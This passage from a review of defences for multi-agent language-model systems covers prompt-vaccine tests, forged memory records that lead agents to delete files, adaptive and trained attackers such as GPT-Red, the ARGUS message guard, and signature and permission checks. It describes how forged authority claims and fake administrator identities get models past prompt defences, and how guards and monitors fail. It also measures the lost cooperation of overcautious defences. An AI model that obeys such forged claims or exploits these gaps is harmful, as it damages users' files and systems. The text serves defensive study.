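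An agent that refused everything would be perfectly robust, so the researchers also measured cooperation, the share of harmless but unusual instructions that agents followed. Each cell gives robustness, then cooperation, in percent.

| Model | No defence | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 / 92 | 72 / 80 | 67 / 88 | 94 / 97 | 81 / 96 |
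| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 / 64 | 100 / 29 | 100 / 43 | 94 / 64 | 92 / 63 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81 / 98 | 94 / 68 | 92 / 74 | 78 / 97 | 97 / 97 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81 / 92 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 17 | 100 / 92 | 94 / 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 / 92 | 69 / 64 | 81 / 78 | 50 / 91 | 86 / 91 |
| Average | 76.7 / 87.6 | 87.2 / 53.5 | 87.8 / 59.9 | 83.3 / 88.1 | 90.0 / 87.7 |

The cooperation averages cover the five models shown. The published averages differ from these by at most about one point, apparently because they include a sixth model.

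Both instructions raised average robustness but made agents much less cooperative. With the active instruction, the August version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it followed only 17% of the harmless requests. The vaccines left cooperation almost unchanged. Peigné and colleagues recommend the active vaccine as the most reliable defence. Its average robustness (90.0%) is too close to that of the two instructions to distinguish them with 180 simulations each, so its real advantage over them is that it reduces cooperation much less.

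That drawback may be larger than the test showed. The researchers recorded message histories from agents without any defence and added the defences afterwards. A vaccinated agent therefore had one memory of refusing a request, followed by seven routine messages. An agent vaccinated from the start might have built up a history that showed more suspicion.

The same text protected some models but not others. The passive vaccine made the August GPT-4o fully robust but did nothing for GPT-4o mini, which needed the example of an agent that also warned its colleagues. The instructions seemed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo less robust, as the number of simulations without an explosion fell from 31 out of 36 to 26 and 24, though this could be chance. Without any defence, GPT-3.5 was as robust as GPT-4 Turbo. This may be partly because its agents couldn't coordinate well enough to carry out the attack.

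### Telling the agent to check first

A developer can also tell an agent to check a message for signs of forgery before acting on it. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested this on ten models that managed files and had a deletion tool. A forged record claimed that a deletion was officially authorised. For seven of the models, the table shows the number of trials, out of about 150, in which the model called the deletion tool.

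| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 150 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 149 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 133 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 | 0 |
| o3 | 120 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 150 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 150 | 150 |

The other three models deleted nothing with the instruction and almost nothing without it.

GPT-4.1 mini analysed the record as instructed, concluded that the claim was plausible, and deleted the files. In an earlier version of the study, Leong counted these analyses as successful detection because they contained words such as "fabricated", but the October revision corrects this. In 149 of the 150 responses, the model used such words to deny that anything was wrong, and two judge models never agreed that a response had treated the claim as forged.

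A second experiment, with new records, compared two wordings of the instruction. GPT-4.1 mini deleted files in 6 of 150 trials with the shorter wording and in all 150 with the longer one. The longer wording included a list of warning signs, a question about whether claims seemed authentic or fabricated, and a final direction to go on with the user's request. When Leong added these elements step by step, deletions rose from 7 to 49, 80, 127 and 150. The more thorough instruction therefore gave less protection, probably in part because it permitted the agent to continue.

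Across both wordings, the judges agreed that 2,508 responses expressed doubt about the record, and only 25 of these deleted files. Most of the 509 deletions came from agents that had expressed no clear suspicion. This defence therefore fails mainly because agents misjudge the record, and a further instruction to act on their doubts would prevent few deletions.

Agents can also be suspicious of harmless content. When Leong replaced the forged record with a neutral maintenance note that made no request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still expressed suspicion in all 150 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 in 101 and GPT-5.4 in 87. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the forged record every time and never flagged the neutral note. None of the four models deleted anything under this instruction, so they would have scored equally well on a test that used only forged records.

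A firm rule in the system prompt has a similar weakness. In another test, the prompt gave agents read-only access, and a user asked for a deletion. When a memory record claimed that the agent temporarily had wider permissions, GPT-4.1 mini called the deletion tool in 50 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. An equally long record that gave only a practical reason for the deletion never triggered the call. An attacker may therefore be able to get around a rule by falsely claiming that it no longer applies, without arguing against it.

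Prompt defences can still work well on a particular model. In a test with 100 trials per condition, they cut deletions by GPT-4.1 mini from 100% to 1%, and deletions by GPT-5.1, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro to zero. But developers would have to test the exact wording on the model they use. The effect of Kwon's labels for unverified memory records also varied by model. They protected Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no effect on GPT-4o mini.

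### When the attacker can try again

A model that never follows one forged record may still follow others. In one of Leong's tests, GPT-5.5 never followed a record full of conspicuous claims to authority, but it carried out the deletion in 81% of trials when the record was a polite maintenance notice and in 84% when it was a plain request that claimed no authority. In the first experiment, it always followed a different forged record unless Leong told it to check. In the later test, the model seems to have recognised the usual look of an attack rather than judged who was entitled to order the deletion. However, these agents had no rule against deletion, so following a polite request was not clearly a mistake.

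Leong also built an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote its text after seeing which versions had worked, without knowing the wording of the defence. It attacked GPT-4.1 mini, which was protected by the best single prompt defence Leong had found for that model. Qwen2.5 32B, as the attacker, found a text that succeeded every time within 50 queries. GPT-4o needed 62 queries to find one that succeeded in three of five trials, but this text then worked on all 120 new tasks.

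GPT-4.1 mini failed in all 900 queries when it attacked Claude Sonnet 5. A more capable attacker might have succeeded, which weakens this result as evidence of resistance. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, got past a copy of itself in scenarios where weaker Gemini attackers had always failed.

Hosted models can also change without notice. The attack on GPT-4.1 mini stopped working in later months, and Leong could not determine whether the provider had changed the model. Other models became more vulnerable between tests, although the test scripts had also changed. A developer who has found a wording that works would need to keep retesting it.

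### Training against attacks

Developers can change the model itself through adversarial training, instead of adding a warning to the prompt. They expose the model to attacks and reward it for ignoring them. People can't write enough varied attacks by hand, so, according to *PIPETTE* (2026), AI companies and researchers commonly use an automated attacker to produce them.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example. OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. In each training round, the system picks a task, a model to attack, and a place where outside text could enter, such as a search result or an email. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the model to send private data to an outside address. It tries out texts on that model, reads the responses and submits its best version. Automatic checks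 discard attacks that change anything a real attacker couldn't reach.

GPT-Red, the attacker, earns a reward if its attack succeeds. The defended model earns one for both resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it gains little from refusing everything. Both models then update, so the attacker must find new methods as the old ones stop working. When the researchers trained an attacker against only one model, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many models trained it to look for each one's weaknesses.

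The researchers ran a controlled comparison on a smaller GPT-5 model, using attacks in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. They trained copies of the model against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its texts first, and an attacker that learned alongside the defended model. Training against the third attacker produced the fastest gains and the most robust model. This is the best evidence that the method itself works, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways.

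Wallace and colleagues report several results for GPT-5.6, all from OpenAI's own tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks and kinds of task kept out of training | Resisted in more than 50% and up to 89% of cases, depending on the set |
| Human attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' competition | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
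| Invented reasoning in the style of the model's own | Resisted in 95.9% of cases, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

Judging by the last result, training can do a lot against the attack that Ye and colleagues had discovered independently, even though the model still receives all text in one stream. The human-written attacks were a much easier test, because their writers had aimed them at older models. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), gives a similar reason for building a trained attacker, which is that the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests.

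The figure below 4% is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually succeeded could be considerably higher. GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, although it could try its texts on GPT-5.6 before submitting them. In the researchers' experiments, later versions of an attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating any given version of the defended model, and attackers trained against a fixed model became especially good at beating it. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would therefore probably do better than GPT-Red, though nobody has published how much better.

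Wallace and colleagues, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), note that models trained on limited sets of attacks stay vulnerable to adaptive ones. They expect their method to keep up with adaptive attacks because each more robust model gives the next attacker a harder target to practise on. This works only while the developer's attacker is at least as good as the real ones.

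The training tasks covered web search, email, tool calls, coding and computer use, and the attacker could usually alter only one tool reply or a few files, so the setting did not resemble a debate. An attack succeeded if the model took an unwanted action or broke a rule, both of which are fairly easy to check automatically. The right response to an injected claim, however, depends on whether the claim is true. A model rewarded for ignoring everything its peers assert would resist false claims but would also fail to learn from true ones.

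### Guards that read the messages

A separate model can check messages between agents before they arrive. One such guard is ARGUS, described in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025). It splits each message into sentences, compares them with its model's stored knowledge, and rewrites the parts it classifies as false.

Reading every message would be expensive, so ARGUS watches a limited number of connections. Before the first round, it ranks them by how many of the shortest routes between agents pass through each one:

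importance of a connection = sum, over all pairs of agents, of (shortest routes through that connection ÷ all shortest routes)

In a chain from A to B to C to D, the connection between B and C lies on four routes (A to C, A to D, B to C and B to D), while each of the others lies on three. ARGUS would therefore rank the B-to-C connection highest, although it also tries to cover as many different senders as possible. In each round, the guard notes what an attacker seems to want the group to believe. For the next round, it favours connections that carried messages close in meaning to that goal, as well as busy and central ones.

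The researchers tested ARGUS on 108 practical tasks, each with a set of plausible false arguments prepared in advance. They put these arguments in one agent's system prompt, in a database shared by all the agents, or in one agent's tool. A judge model then rated from 0 to 10 how closely the group's final output matched the attacker's goal. The table gives averages calculated from the published results for groups running on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

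| Defence | Score: one agent's prompt | Score: shared database | Score: one agent's tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 70.8% |
| Agents told to re-examine information | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 72.2% |
| Connections to suspicious agents cut | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 70.7% |
| ARGUS | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 78.0% |

G-Safeguard, which cuts connections between agents, reduced the spread of false claims from a compromised tool as much as ARGUS did. But it did not increase the number of tasks the group completed, perhaps because the group also lost the useful work of the agents it had cut off. Every agent could also still read the shared database. A guard that corrects a message can keep the rest of the sender's contribution.

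ARGUS removed only part of the damage. Without an attack, the average score was 1.3 and the groups completed 87.5% of tasks. ARGUS thus prevented about 38% of the rise in the score. The researchers also report a gain of about 10 points in completed tasks, but that figure seems to compare ARGUS with an attacked group from a different experiment. The table shows a gain of 7 points.

ARGUS lowered the score by 34% on GPT-4o mini, 28% on GPT-4o, 29% on DeepSeek-V3 and 17% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. These reductions didn't clearly follow the models' ability. The guard apparently ran on the same model as the agents it protected, so the experiment can't show whether a strong guard would protect weak agents. That would be useful to know, since one strong guard could cost less than upgrading every agent.

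Giving ARGUS the correct information for each task barely helped. The scores fell from 3.5 to 3.3 for the agent's prompt, from 3.9 to 3.8 for the database and from 2.8 to 2.5 for the tool, so a lack of knowledge explains little of what ARGUS missed in these tasks. False claims may have travelled over connections it wasn't watching, or the agents may have kept believing claims they had already accepted. Which connections ARGUS watched clearly mattered, because most of its benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues stopped it from moving to new ones between rounds.

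Knowledge would matter more outside this test, because Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts what the model already knows. They acknowledge that recent or changing facts would require other defences. Refined false evidence is another difficulty, since in *The Facade of Truth* it persuaded models asked directly to judge a claim's credibility, which is essentially the guard's job.

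A guard also gives the attacker a new target. It reads the injected content and can rewrite other agents' messages, so an attacker who misled the guard would gain more influence than one who misled an ordinary agent. The ARGUS tests used a prepared set of false arguments, and no attacker revised them to get past the guard.

### Checks outside the model

The defences described so far all depend on a model detecting something suspicious. Ordinary code can enforce some limits without interpreting a message. Leong built a monitor with two such checks, one on what reaches the agent and one on what the agent does.

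The first check uses signatures. A program allowed to write to the agent's memory uses a secret key and the text of each record to compute a short code. No one without the key can produce a valid code, and changing the text makes the old code invalid. The monitor discards every record without a valid code before the model sees it.

The second check uses permission tokens. Before the agent starts work, the system issues a token that specifies which action the agent may take and in which directory. The model never sees the token. When the agent calls the deletion tool, the monitor compares the call with the token and blocks anything that doesn't match.

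Leong tested the monitor in 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The monitor rejected all 750 records that were unsigned, forged, altered or reused. In the other trials, the agents tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted directory, and none of the attempts succeeded. In 34 of them, the path looked permitted but led outside the directory through a shortcut in the file system. A check that compared only the written path would have allowed those 34.

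Leong stresses that these results test whether the code works, not how well it would withstand a determined attacker. But they show why such checks protect weak and strong models equally. In an earlier test, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.1 attempted a forbidden deletion in 99–100% of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. With the token check in place, none of the four made an unauthorised deletion.

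A signature check works equally well however persuasive the attacker is. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attack the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a price to $0.50 by inventing information that identified the sender as an administrator. If the system had verified the sender's identity in code, it would not have had to rely on the model to detect the false claim.

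An attacker can still look for mistakes in the code or steal the key. A test of 473 attacks on Leong's monitor found one flaw, which Leong then fixed. The monitor also covers only the routes connected to it. If it checks memory records but not tool replies, an attacker can put the same text in a tool reply.

A harder problem arises when a trusted program signs text that an attacker wrote, because the signature is valid and the record reaches the agent. In 42 such trials, the system had also issued a valid token for a directory, and the agents deleted files there in 31. The signature and token checks had both worked as designed. The agents had permission to delete the files, but their users had not asked them to.

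In a multi-agent system, any agent that reads outside content and reports on it can act as this trusted program. A signature on its report proves which agent sent it, but not that the report is true or that the agent reached its conclusion without being manipulated. The misled compliance agent in Paul and Nandy's example would put a genuine signature on its approval.

Designers can restrict actions further by separating control from data. The system plans its steps using only the user's request, before any agent reads outside content. That content can then fill in details, such as a date or an amount, but can't add a step. An injected instruction to delete files would have no effect if the plan contained no deletion, but a false invoice could still change the amount of a planned payment.

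Such limits can therefore block an action but not a false belief. In a debate, an agent that adopts a wrong answer calls no forbidden tool and exceeds no permission, so the code has no rule to apply. Code can help if there is an independent way to check the claim, though there may be none for a judgement about evidence. For example, code can run a program that an agent says is correct, or look up a colleague's clearance in a staff directory, which eliminated the errors in Kwon's access test.

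### The cost of distrust

Strict limits can also block legitimate work. In another of Leong's tests, filtering requests by their source reduced successful attacks from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every harmless request from a user or a tool that needed special permission.

Whether such a price is worth paying depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose that a share q of unusual requests are attacks, and that a successful attack is H times as bad as refusing a legitimate request. A defence is then worthwhile if

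q × attacks prevented × H > (1 − q) × legitimate requests lost

With the August version of GPT-4o in Peigné and colleagues' laboratory, the passive instruction prevented 19.4 explosions per 100 attacks, but the model followed 65.6 fewer harmless requests per 100. If one unusual request in 100 is an attack, the instruction is worth using only when a successful attack does more than 335 times as much harm as refusing a harmless request (H > 335). It would therefore be worth using to prevent an explosion, but not a misfiled document. The passive vaccine prevented as many explosions with this model without reducing cooperation, so it would be better at any value of H. The calculation is rough because the researchers measured robustness for the whole laboratory and cooperation for single agents.

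With injected claims, the cost is that agents stop accepting corrections. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning lowered harmful revision under unanimously wrong peers by 27.4 points, but it also lowered beneficial revision under unanimously correct ones by 20.2 points. If p is the share of questions the agent gets right at first, and q the probability that its peers are all wrong rather than all right, this kind of resistance raises accuracy if

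p × q × 27.4 > (1 − p) × (1 − q) × 20.2

| Questions the agent first gets right | Resistance helps if peers are wrong more often than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 42% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 8% |

The formula leaves out any direct effect of reasoning on the agent's first answer, and it assumes that peers are wrong equally often on easy and hard questions. Still, it shows that the same degree of stubbornness can help an able agent and harm a weak one. An agent that is usually right seldom needs its peers' corrections and has many right answers they could talk it out of. A weak agent does need those corrections, so a defence that makes it ignore them could lower its accuracy more than the attacks would.

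A better defence would make agents reject more false claims without rejecting more true ones. Developers could train for this by rewarding an agent both for keeping a correct answer under pressure and for giving up a wrong one when a peer has a better argument. GPT-5.6's training used a similar balance for actions, since the model had to resist the attack and still finish the user's task. For claims, every false message in the training data would need a true counterpart with the same tone, confidence and amount of evidence. Otherwise, an agent could earn rewards by learning to distrust a certain style of message.
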